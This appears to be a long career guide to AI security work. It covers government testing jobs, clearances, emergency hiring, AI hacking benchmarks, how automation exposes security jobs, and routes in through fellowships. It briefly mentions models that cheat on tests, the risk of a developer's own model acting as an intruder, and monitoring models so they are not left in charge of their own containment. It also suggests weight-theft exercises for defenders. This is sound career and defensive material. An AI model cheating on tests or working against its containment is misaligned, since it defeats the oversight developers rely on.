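The British advert offering £65,000 to £145,000 is for the testing work. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* invites cybersecurity experts and software engineers of any seniority to get in touch, even if no listed vacancy suits them. Recruits might test a model before its release, as the team did with Claude Mythos Preview, or investigate whether a model has cheated in a test. They would learn a great deal about how AI attacks computers, but their work would not include protecting model weights.

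The lowest of the five salary levels pays £65,000–£75,000 and the highest pays £145,000. The £145,000 consists of a basic civil service salary of £76,475 and a technical allowance of £68,525. Candidates should ask whether pension contributions depend on the total or just the basic salary. At $1.35 to the pound, the top figure is about $196,000, well below the lowest salary in the earlier table of developers' security jobs.

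The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, which is unusual in this field. It applies stricter civil service rules to non-technical jobs. The NSA and FBI hire only American citizens, and GCHQ requires British citizenship.

CAISSI also requires American citizenship, and most of its work is in person, in Washington or San Francisco. Its agent security team comes closest to protecting AI. It studies how attackers hijack agents or poison training data, and writes guidance for developers. However, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* said at the end of September 2026 that none of the center's six teams was hiring. One team accepts outside researchers through a fellowship with application rounds in February and August. In late 2025, the center was also considering guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With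 CAISI*.

Some federal jobs pay more than the General Schedule allows. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000, which is still $50,000 below the lowest starting salary for an Anthropic security engineer.

### How someone gets a clearance

A person can't apply for an American clearance alone. The process usually goes like this:

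1. An agency, or a company with classified contracts, offers the person a job and sponsors the application.
2. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record.
3. Investigators check the answers against official records. For a Top Secret clearance they also interview the applicant and people who know them, and some intelligence agencies use a lie detector.
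4. An official weighs any problems, including how serious and how recent they are, and decides whether to grant the clearance.
5. The employer approves access to particular secrets. The government continues to check records for new problems for as long as the person holds the clearance.

A Secret clearance, the lower level, typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to "sensitive compartmented information", which covers much intelligence work, can take six months to more than a year. These estimates date from November 2025. Some cases can take longer, especially if the applicant has lived abroad. Some applicants get an interim clearance and can start part of the work sooner.

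Past drug use doesn't always disqualify applicants, but some people, particularly in Silicon Valley, don't apply because of it. Lying about it is usually worse, because a false answer on the questionnaire is a crime and gives investigators a reason to doubt everything else they say. Applicants with relatives abroad are likely to be asked whether a foreign government could put pressure on them. It is wise to keep a current job until the clearance comes through.

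British vetting has several levels. Everyone at the AI Security Institute needs a basic check of identity and criminal record, and the institute strongly prefers people who could also pass a Counter Terrorist Check. That check and the next level, Security Check, usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, the level for regular access to the most sensitive secrets, usually requires ten years. A newly arrived researcher could therefore test models at the institute but would usually have to wait years for some intelligence work.

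### Months to hire, days to respond

These delays would be particularly damaging in an emergency. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, written with the Institute for Law & AI, examines how quickly the American government could bring in outside experts. In one of its seven scenarios, anarchist hackers steal a model with strong biological design abilities and post its weights online. The government would need people to judge how dangerous the model was, advise on limiting the harm, and help other developers avoid the same attack.

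Most people with these skills work outside government. O'Brien and colleagues considered three existing ways to hire them and found a serious drawback in each.

| Route | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The government can share the cost with the expert's employer | Excludes for-profit companies, including the developers |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from companies | They may not do work that regular staff already do |
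| Schedule A appointment | Allows a wider range of work | The employer cannot share the cost |

Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months. If the hackers posted the weights on 1 March, an expert hired in response might start between June and September, by which time anyone who wanted a copy would have one.

The first of the six proposals is for agencies to find out which AI security experts they already employ, because nobody keeps a full list of those with clearances. Agencies should also write emergency clauses into future contracts and train recruiters to assess technical candidates. The other three proposals would open hiring routes to company staff, speed up clearances, and create a national AI reserve corps.

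The reserve corps is the most ambitious proposal, and the only one that O'Brien and colleagues think might be enough by itself. Its members would keep their normal jobs but get security clearances in advance, train together and be available at short notice. Their pay and job protection would be similar to those of military reservists. This would cost much less than keeping hundreds of specialists on the government's payroll, and the members' knowledge would stay current.

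Developers most need their own experts during a crisis involving AI, so many reservists might be unavailable to the government. If only two in five could leave their jobs that week, the government would need a reserve of 50, with the right mix of skills, to get 20 specialists. A reservist from one developer might also have to inspect a rival's secrets, so officials would need to decide before the emergency who may see what. Otherwise, legal review could use up the time saved by giving reservists security clearances in advance.

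Federal conflict-of-interest rules can also deter engineers who own shares in a developer. These engineers may have to sell their shares or stay out of decisions that affect the company. Few people will sell shares for a posting of a few weeks, and staying out of those decisions could rule out the most useful work.

Part of the idea, O'Brien and colleagues' main proposal, has since become official policy. NSPM-11 directed the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, to create an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of vetted outside experts, though that order is still far from a working reserve. The same month, Horizon, which places technical experts in government, started a fellowship for faster appointments.

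### Depending on the companies for expertise

Bringing in company experts solves one problem but makes it harder for the government to check what the companies tell it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology. Of these, 87% had worked for the American government or still did, and the median respondent had ten years' government experience.

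Respondents worried that relying on the industry's expertise could lead to regulatory capture, in which officials end up serving the companies they should oversee. They also thought the government had no dependable way to verify what developers say their models can do, which they blamed on years of underinvestment in testing and the lack of independent evaluation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Officials may therefore have to take companies' claims "on faith rather than measurement".

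The survey collected opinions and did not test any agency's abilities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported it, and more than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People with less interest in the subject might be less worried. But many respondents were criticising institutions they knew from the inside, and CAISSI's budget makes their complaint credible. They answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so that incident did not cause their concern.

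CAISSI and the AI Security Institute both run their own tests, so "no independent evaluation" slightly overstates the situation in either country. But they need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, and a company that can withdraw its cooperation has some power over the tester. As of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' voluntary promises, including those in the White House Accord.

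The survey also gives ordinary security specialists a reason to consider government. Respondents thought basic cybersecurity failures would be the most likely cause of several AI disasters, including the theft of model weights. An official who can tell whether a developer has configured its access controls properly may be as useful as one who understands how the model works.

### Whether the job is worth the pay cut

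Officials can see intelligence about attackers that no company has, and a single warning may help every developer. But the agency decides whether to issue that warning, and a junior analyst who knows that a company is in danger may not be allowed to tell it. Secrecy also makes it hard for analysts to show later employers what they achieved.

Politics can also disrupt the work. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall resigned in July after three months, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US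 AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

The Associated Press (AP) reported in November that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials could alter or suppress findings the industry disliked, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring more money. The AP also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, but NIST now lists recent guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and a draft on evaluation that is open for comment until February 2027. However, the latest assessments of named models on NIST's list cover Chinese models, so they do little to help the public check American companies' claims.

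An engineer who leaves a $320,000 job at an AI developer for a federal job paying $195,000 gives up $250,000 over two years, before counting shares. The engineer may recover some of that by returning to industry, since developers now recruit from the CIA and FBI. The move back helps the engineer's career, but the agency loses someone it spent months clearing and years training. The engineer may still protect the same models from inside the company, but can no longer check its claims on the public's behalf.

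Temporary government jobs are a sensible compromise for people who can't afford a whole career on public pay. Tech Force, a federal programme started in 2025, places technologists in agencies for fixed periods, and the White House has told it to recruit more cybersecurity staff. An American citizen who can get a post at the NSA working directly with developers, or at the FBI working on spying cases, would do work that no company can offer. CAISSI is harder to recommend while it has no permanent director and no vacancies. For most other nationalities, the AI Security Institute is by far the most accessible choice, if they are happy to test models rather than guard them.

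## How AI that can attack and defend changes the value of human skill

Anyone considering one of these jobs also has to ask how long employers will need people to do it. AI does part of the work, so each task takes fewer human hours. But it also creates more tasks, because it makes attacks easier and gives organisations more code and more AI agents to protect.

If AI does a share *a* of the work on each task, and the number of tasks grows by a factor *g*, human hours change by a factor of *g* × (1 − *a*).

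| Share of each task that AI does | Growth in tasks that keeps human hours steady | Human hours if tasks only double |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | No change |
| 75% | 4 times | Fall by half |
| 90% | 10 times | Fall by 80% |
| 99% | 100 times | Fall by 98% |

A rise in attacks can protect jobs only where people still do much of the work despite AI. Automation goes furthest in work that is repetitive, digital and easy to check, such as sorting alerts, searching code for flaws and trying known attacks on a network. The extra attacks mostly create work in fixing flaws, cleaning up after break-ins and deciding what AI agents may access.

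### From three successes in ten to every run

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs the test. Citing the model's hacking ability, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could secure their software.

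At that point, hiring a person was arguably still better value. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, estimated that each AI success cost $2,900 to $3,500, because most attempts failed. He thought an expert would take 14 hours, succeed the first time and charge $1,750 to $2,625. The Decoder estimated that a person would need about 20 hours, which would make the prices roughly equal.

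By December the comparison was out of date. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps had built a harder network, Zero Energy, which followed many of the usual recommendations for defence and, unlike earlier tests, had no weak path for the models to find. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models broke into the network in every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

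GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median of $168 and 15.4 hours, according to TNW's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its predecessor cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. At Bowley's rates, $168 buys about an hour of an expert's time. The models also worked more like researchers than before, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools.

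The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company would have had many hours to notice the intruder. AISI nevertheless said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold. OpenAI defines this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

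The best human attackers may still have an edge. The security start-up Irregular tested models on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" group.

Cheap attacks also undermine the assumptions behind RAND's security levels. The $1 million budget that RAND assumed for a crime syndicate at SL3 would pay for nearly 6,000 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. Criminals can't simply buy that model without its safeguards, but they can download open models. The AI Security Institute found that open models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months in its 2025 cyber tests, and by less in later tests, though it warned that they might not match the closed models' most recent gains. If they do match them, a developer that has prepared for a ten-person syndicate may face attacks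 that used to require a state.

### Flaws pile up faster than fixes

Between January and mid-November 2026, organisations recorded more than 100,000 software flaws, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in October, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

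VulnCheck says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, twice as many flaws means about 1,400 exploited flaws instead of 700 or fewer. Yet in early November, British officials said experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with discoveries. VulnCheck and the officials may be measuring different things, since one small attack is enough to make a flaw count as exploited.

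Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses exploited was new, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). So far, AI-assisted attacks seem mainly to harm organisations that neglect basic security, and those organisations need people who can get it done.

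Finding software flaws used to be the scarce skill, but fixing them is now the bottleneck. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had been fixed. Some of the reports were presumably recent, so the final share should be higher. But somebody has to confirm each flaw, change the code without breaking anything else, and persuade users to install the new version. AI can help with all of this, but it can't make a hospital take its booking system offline for an afternoon to install an update.

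Dave Chismon of the NCSC has argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon began with the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical problems. Defenders also have to keep a business running, so an agent that crashes a server may cause the outage it was meant to prevent, whereas an attacker whose agent crashes one has only wasted some time.

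The AI Security Institute used frontier models to look for badly configured settings in its own cloud systems. It reported that the models found some, but that methods requiring more human effort gave clearer and more useful results.

Cost is another obstacle. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, argues that attackers will run open models for almost nothing, while defenders pay retail prices for frontier models and also have decades of old code to repair (Constantin, *'Patch Tuesday will lead to Ransom Wednesday'*, 2026). He was explaining why he had joined Cognition, which plans to sell cheaper security tools. His argument is sound for a school district or a small bank, but it hardly applies to a frontier developer, which has the best models first and doesn't pay retail. Security teams at AI developers will therefore probably automate their work sooner than the rest of the profession,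 even though they face some of the most capable attackers.

### What employers say is changing

The two largest recent surveys of the profession come from organisations that sell training and qualifications.

SANS, a training company, surveyed 947 security and personnel managers for a report it released in March 2026. 60% said the bigger problem was that their team lacked the right skills, and 40% said it was that they could not hire enough people. SANS also found that AI was affecting the size and structure of 74% of teams. However, SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026) explains that the question measured how much teams had changed, not whether they had grown or shrunk, and that the most common answer was "slight". Only 16% of organisations reported cutting headcount, according to SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026).

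The same caution applies to the claim that analysts are losing their jobs first. SANS writes that analysts "lead reductions" at 32%, ahead of threat intelligence analysts at 26% and incident responders at 22%. But the title of the chart behind these numbers is about AI changing the mix of tasks in each role, so the figures may include many people who kept their jobs and now do different work. Attack testers came last, at 15%. That ranking is probably out of date, because SANS collected its answers before Mythos Preview, and the newest models have become good at attack testing.

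Few of the surveyed teams resemble a frontier developer's, as 42% had ten people or fewer. More than half of the respondents were in North America. The share who put skills first was 52% in the previous year's survey, but that survey had nearly 3,400 respondents (SANS, 2025), so some of the rise may come from asking different people. SANS also benefits if employers decide to train the staff they have.

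ISC2 (2025), which owns the well-known CISSP security qualification, surveyed 16,029 practitioners and found a similar shift in concern from the number of workers to their skills. It stopped publishing its estimate of how many more workers the profession needs. Among respondents, 28% already used AI security tools and another 41% were testing or evaluating them. Most were positive about AI's effects, and 73% expected it to create more specialised skills, though 28% felt less confident that their own careers would last.

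This sample is much larger, but ISC2 collected the answers in July and August 2025, when no model could complete even AISI's weakly defended network. Only 5% of the respondents were junior staff and 3% were out of work, so the survey provides little evidence about the people AI is most likely to affect first. A skills gap also doesn't mean employers are hiring. In the same survey, 39% reported hiring freezes and 24% reported layoffs in their organisation's security team, which ISC2 linked mainly to tight budgets.

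### Which jobs look most exposed

The next table sorts the work by how soon AI seems likely to do most of it. The order is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Work | Exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts | Very high | AI already does almost all the first sorting at OpenAI |
| Finding flaws and routine attack testing | Very high | A model can try thousands of times and tell when it has succeeded |
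| Writing and installing fixes | High for writing, lower for installing | Other people have to accept the disruption |
| Designing systems and settling trade-offs | Medium | The right answer depends on what colleagues will tolerate |
| Judging whether to trust a person | Fairly low | Few past cases to learn from, and mistakes harm innocent people |
| Guarding buildings and inspecting hardware | Low | Somebody has to be there |
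| Answering for decisions | Low, but with few posts | Boards, courts and customers want a responsible person |

Many job titles cover several rows. AI threatens the job of a detection engineer who mostly reads alerts sooner than that of one who decides what to record and when to cut off a researcher's access. Kessel, in *Why This is the Year Roles Start to Re-Platform*, expects analysts to move into supervising AI systems and people to keep deciding whether to isolate a machine or notify a regulator. This is a practitioner's opinion, but it fits the evidence about fixes.

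Hardware jobs also vary in how much of the work AI could take over. Chip designers do most of their work on a computer, so a model could do much of it. Opening a server to look for an added part is harder to automate, at least until robots improve. In personnel security, AI can easily search the records, but an investigator still has to talk to an employee who may be frightened or lying.

Frontier developers also have reason to keep people involved because it would be unwise to leave their models entirely in charge of their own containment. This creates a need for people who can check an AI's work, which takes more skill than supervising a trusted tool. Developers may not need many of these people, since they can use older, weaker models that they trust more for some of the monitoring.

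### If most of it goes soon

A pessimist would say the table shows only the order in which the jobs will disappear. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of 8 months in November 2025. Newer models then exceeded the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

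If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold in two years and 200-fold in three. AI that can now do a task that takes an expert an hour would, in three years, be able to do one that takes five working weeks. Even at the slower rate, task length would grow 23-fold in three years.

This argument is strong for technical tasks with a clear end point. It is weaker for a design review or an interview with a suspected thief, because nobody can score those quickly, and a trend in test results doesn't measure how soon a board will trust AI with them. But employers can cut jobs without fully automating any of them. If AI lets one security architect do the work of five, a company may need fewer architects even if it still requires a person to approve every design.

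The pessimistic view matters most to people who are years from being qualified. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that AI takes over a particular job. Someone who needs three years of training then has a 51% chance (0.8³) of finding the job still there. That figure is 73% if the yearly chance is 10%, and 22% if it is 40%. These yearly chances are invented, but they show why the length of training matters. A systems administrator who could be useful in six months faces a much smaller risk than a first-year degree student.

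People also used to learn the job by doing junior work. An analyst who had read ten thousand alerts developed a sense of what an intrusion looks like, but AI now reads most of those alerts. SANS still treats the loss of this apprenticeship as a hypothesis. Its chief executive, James Lyne, warned that if too few people learn the foundations, the profession will later run short of experts. A shortage would help the juniors who do get in, but getting in will be hard because employers already have little trouble filling entry-level posts.

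For a beginner, a long and expensive course that leads only to alert analysis or routine attack testing now looks like a poor investment. It makes more sense to start paid work early in a job running real systems, use AI heavily from the start, and practise finding its mistakes. A student with several years of study left would do better with a broad degree in computer science or electronics, which would still be useful if the security job they had in mind disappeared.

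## Moving from conventional cybersecurity

Experienced security professionals can often move into this field without going back to study. 80,000 Hours advises them to start applying while they are still exploring the field, because they may find work sooner than they expect.

Many cybersecurity professionals never look for work protecting frontier AI, partly because "AI security" means something else to them. *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, a 2026 essay by the founder of Mileva Security Labs, argues that most of the profession takes the term to mean protecting their own employer from data breaches, ransomware and trouble with regulators. When they look for openings, they mostly find jobs securing the AI tools that ordinary businesses have bought. Mileva is an Australian company that trains security teams, and its founder sells a course on the subject, but the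 complaint is believable because even the AI developers' own job adverts use "security" for several kinds of work.

### What carries over and what is new

Threat modelling means working out what an attacker wants, how they might get it and which routes to block first. It works for model weights much as it does for payment records. Nearly all the tools would also be familiar to a cloud engineer from a bank. Anthropic's guide for candidates lists Amazon's and Google's clouds, Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many machines) and Terraform (which sets up cloud systems from written instructions).

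Ordinary security knowledge can be new to AI researchers. 80,000 Hours notes that much of the early research on controlling untrustworthy models overlooked sandboxing, which security engineers had already developed for related problems.

| Familiar skill | What changes at a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| Threat modelling | The best state hackers are an expected enemy |
| Access control | Many of the users are AI agents |
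| Cloud and network security | Thousands of chips work on one task for weeks |
| Incident response | The intruder may be the company's own model |
| Thinking like an attacker | A model's answers and training data are also ways in |

Most companies treat an attack by a leading state as bad luck that they can't afford to prevent. A security engineer who has learned to accept that risk can no longer do so when protecting frontier AI. This is one reason Chaver's list of scarce people starts with those who have worked in national security, at frontier developers or at the largest cloud companies.

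Some good security habits, such as installing urgent updates promptly, are also harder to keep during AI training. A web company can install an urgent update by restarting its servers one at a time, without customers noticing. In a large training run, the chips depend on one another, so restarting one machine may stop them all. If 10,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a restart that loses half an hour of work wastes $10,000. The engineer has to plan updates around the run or protect the machine in another way until the next pause.

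Agents complicate access control because most companies review permissions by checking whether a person still does the same job. An agent may exist for only one afternoon, and its task may change halfway through. Anthropic calls long-running agents "a new class of identity". Designing short-lived permissions to fit each task is harder than giving each department access to a set of folders.

Research culture is probably the hardest of these differences to learn from a book. Someone who has spent ten years at a company where the security department had the final say will need to get used to researchers who argue back, sometimes with good reason.

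### Four moves

| Present job | Nearest job | Main gap | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud security engineer | Infrastructure security engineer at a developer | How companies train and serve models | A coding test at the first interview |
| Incident responder | Detection and response engineer | Telling an agent's mistake from an attack | AI already does the routine part of the job |
| Counterintelligence officer | Insider-risk investigator | Working without a government's powers | Few openings, and a secret track record |
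| Hardware security engineer | Hardware security at a developer or chipmaker | Protecting many suppliers' machines at once | Few openings |

The projects below are suggestions, and none needs access to a frontier model.

A cloud engineer could start by guarding a small open model on a rented server. A model with a billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes. The engineer puts it on a private network, lets a separate program pass questions and answers, and limits other outbound traffic to 1 megabit a second, so that copying the weights takes about four and a half hours. The engineer then tries to steal the weights without setting off an alarm. The most instructive part may be moving the model to a second server for a legitimate reason, which requires making an exception to the limit without letting a thief use it too.

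That project also gives the engineer something to present in interviews. According to Anthropic's guide, its interviews for security engineers begin with coding, followed by a system design exercise, a discussion of a past project, and further interviews split over two days. People who have mostly reviewed settings or written audit reports should practise programming before they apply.

Two early Anthropic employees came to its security work from different backgrounds. Nova DasSarma had been a system administrator for university research teams and then a data engineer, according to 80,000 Hours' *Nova DasSarma information security and AI systems*. By 2022 she was responsible for Anthropic's security and for getting as much useful computing as possible out of its machines. Jason Clinton came from a more conventional security job. According to Databricks' speaker biography *Jason Clinton*,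 he spent more than a decade at Google, where he last led infrastructure security for the Chrome browser and worked on defending it against advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that stay hidden in a network for a long time. He joined Anthropic in April 2023 as its first CISO and is now deputy CISO.

Incident responders should learn how agents behave when nothing is wrong. They could give a coding agent a broken program to repair on an isolated machine, plant a fake password in a file the agent doesn't need, and repeat the task a hundred times. Opening that file would be strong evidence of wrongdoing by a person, but an agent may open it only because it is searching every file for an error message. The responders can then try to write a rule that distinguishes agents that only open the file from agents that try to use the password, and count how often the rule is wrong.

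In one advert for this work, Anthropic asks for at least three years of software engineering, at least five years of detection, incident response or threat hunting, or both. Someone who has never worked as a programmer can therefore qualify, though Anthropic also wants people who pick up new programming languages quickly. Jackie Bow has worked as both an analyst and an engineer during more than 15 years in security, according to Databricks' *Jackie Bow*. She studied malware and helped young companies set up their security teams. At Anthropic she is technical lead of a team that builds tools to sort alerts and speed up investigations, according to the company's article on its own use of Claude. Being able to build such tools is an analyst's best protection as the handling of routine alerts is automated.

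A counterintelligence officer could use the public court record of the Ding case to write a dated list of the warning signs, noting beside each whether an employer could lawfully have seen it, who would have noticed, and how many honest employees would have looked the same. This is good practice for working without warrants or intercepted messages. It also avoids classified material, which matters because former American intelligence officers usually have to submit writing about their work for official review before publishing it.

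Secrecy is a handicap for these officers. Mileva's founder was acting technical director of the AI hub at the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the NSA, in 2023, before starting the company in a field where, in the essay's words, "the only evidence that this was a real problem was classified". Customers wouldn't pay to hear about highly capable AI but would pay for help with privacy and compliance, so the company sold that. Officers applying to a developer need to adapt in a similar way, by describing their methods and judgement instead of their cases. Some insider-risk job adverts also ask for five years of software engineering, which rules out most case officers. Chaver suggests policy research organisations such as RAND as another way in, because they also value national security experience.

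A hardware security engineer could complete a first project in a few hours on a rented server with confidential computing. The engineer sets up a key server for a small model, checks that it rejects a machine running altered software, and then sends it an approved machine's attestation from the day before. A poorly designed key server will accept the old attestation. Requiring the chip to sign a new random number each time prevents this. Finally, the engineer lists the attacks that would still work, starting with someone opening the case.

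An engineer who has spent years on one chip will be unused to the range of equipment at an AI developer. Anthropic's hardware team has to protect processors, network switches and the small controllers that manage servers without slowing training. Chaver says anyone with this background should work on hardware protections in data centres instead of writing monitoring software for developers. This is sensible because plenty of other people can write the software. She adds that the shortlisted problems overlap enough for people to switch if their first choice proves intractable.

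The people described above all succeeded, and DasSarma and Clinton joined Anthropic when it was small. Someone with the same CV might find it harder to get hired now.

### Routes in and their terms

Someone with a strong record may not need a programme. The man who writes tl;dr sec, a popular security newsletter, was happy at Semgrep, which makes software that looks for flaws in code, when an OpenAI recruiter contacted him. His post *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security* gives his new colleagues' wish to secure the world's software as one reason he accepted. He now leads OpenAI's "Cyber" efforts. His account is mostly about protecting other people's software, so it tells readers more about that work than about guarding model weights.

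Chaver recommends that people who aren't ready to apply or aren't sure where they fit talk to advisers at Heron, which specialises in information security careers. Heron also runs a research fellowship, which the next table compares with three other programmes. Its sources are the *Heron AI Security Fellowship* listing, a call for applications from AI Security Bootcamp, Anthropic's fellowship advert from May 2026, and an announcement by MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers.

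| Programme | Whom it suits | Terms | Most recent dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron fellowship | Security or cryptography specialists who want to keep their jobs | Four months, remote, 8–30 hours a week; $1,000–$2,000 per completed stage | Applications closed 27 December 2025 |
| AI Security Bootcamp | Experienced security professionals | Seven days in Singapore; 10–12 places; teaching and accommodation free | 20–26 April 2026 |
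| Anthropic Fellows, AI security | Python programmers who want to do research | Four months full-time; $3,850 a week in the US, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | 18 October 2026 deadline for January 2027 |
| MATS | People who want to become safety researchers | $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing, housing, meals and travel | Applications for autumn 2026 closed 7 June |

These dates will soon be outdated, but they show roughly when to look. MATS now runs three times a year, and Anthropic accepts applications at any time.

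The Heron fellowship is the easiest to combine with a job. It takes eight hours a week for four months, or about 140 hours, which is enough for a modest piece of research in a small team. It pays a stipend, but not enough to replace a salary. Applicants don't need AI experience. According to Heron AI Security's application form, they choose three projects from a list and send a sample of their work.

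AI Security Bootcamp said its first course, in London in August 2025, spent four weeks teaching security to AI safety researchers and engineers. The second taught AI to security professionals in seven days, plus preparatory work. The shorter length fits 80,000 Hours' view that AI is easier to learn than security, although a smaller budget would also explain it. Participants in the second course first modelled the threats to an AI system, then attacked and defended it later in the week. They also covered the theft of model weights, flaws in the software that separates programs on AI chips, data centre security and the control of misbehaving models. The organisers chose participants through an application, a short exercise and a half-hour interview.

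Anthropic's fellows mainly use public models and outside systems. Anthropic's examples of their security projects include AI agents that found weaknesses worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts, and a quick way to block new methods of getting round a model's safeguards. This research is useful, but it teaches little about running the company's own defences, so an experienced cloud engineer would do better to apply for an infrastructure job. The fellowship suits a penetration tester who wants to try research and already has the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows.

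Coefficient Giving offers funding to people who fit none of these programmes. Chaver, who works there, points to its Career Development and Transition Funding. This is open to people who think they could contribute but have no specific job or project in mind, and to those preparing to start an organisation. Founders who are ready to begin can apply through a separate call for proposals on AI governance. 80,000 Hours also lists Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures as possible backers.

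Conferences matter more than usual in such a small field. Mileva's founder had never seen more than a handful of AI security professionals in one room before attending the AI Security Forum in 2023. The people the forum lists include an engineering manager at Meta, a researcher from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Heron's director and Chaver. A newcomer could meet a possible employer, an adviser and a funder there in a single day.

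### What happened to earlier applicants

The best figures come from Anthropic, though they cover all its fellows, not just those in security. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 65% have published work from the fellowship and over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time. In an advert for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it said over 40% of earlier fellows had received job offers, while in the May 2026 advert it gave a range of 25–50%. These figures are compatible if the rate varied between cohorts and some people turned their offers down.

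A third or more is a very good rate for a four-month programme, but someone who resigns from a secure job to take part is still more likely than not to need work elsewhere afterwards. Asking for unpaid leave first would be wise.

MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats this figure but warns that MATS is prestigious and may place people better than most programmes do. The fellows might also have found such work without MATS, because these programmes choose strong candidates. There seem to be no public figures on how often Heron's fellowship, the bootcamp or Coefficient Giving's grants lead to a security job.

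Success rates among fellows also exclude rejected applicants. The same review found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If a programme accepts 3% and its host hires 35% of those, about one applicant in a hundred gets a job that way. The odds may be better for experienced security people, since the programmes designed for them draw on a smaller pool, but there are no figures to show it.

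Rejection is fairly weak evidence that someone is unsuitable. Reviewers may have thousands of applications and little time for each, and similar programmes look for different things. It makes sense to apply to several, and to apply for jobs at the same time.

### Why so few programmes teach this

AI safety training programmes developed mainly to produce researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical fellowships in 2026. It says more programmes for AI security would be valuable, but adds that nobody knows how much security work will remain for people after models like Mythos.

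A shortage of teachers is probably a large part of the problem. A good course needs people who understand both modern AI and attacks by states, and developers pay such people very well to do other work. The best teaching material, such as the details of a real attempt to steal model weights, is also confidential. The large developers may have about 100 security openings at any moment, and a bootcamp with 12 places would have to run eight times to train about that many people.

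Commercial training doesn't fill the gap because employers usually pay for it, and they have much more reason to teach staff about regulations and data leaks than about protecting another company's models. Mileva's founder works around this by advertising compliance and career prospects, then including AI safety in the course. The founder reports that participants end up alarmed about the risks and wanting to act. That may well be true, but this account comes from the person who sells the course and doesn't include how many participants changed jobs.

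### Working without a senior colleague

80,000 Hours warns that people who move from conventional cybersecurity may have colleagues with no security background, especially at small organisations. A security engineer at a bank can ask a colleague to check a design, but at a research non-profit with 15 staff there may be nobody who can spot a mistake in it. Newcomers also have to decide what to work on, because their managers may not supervise them closely.

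This suits some people very well. Someone who likes clear instructions and regular feedback would be miserable, and would be better off at a developer or cloud company with a large security team. Anyone who joins a small organisation would be sensible to arrange an outside reviewer before they need one.

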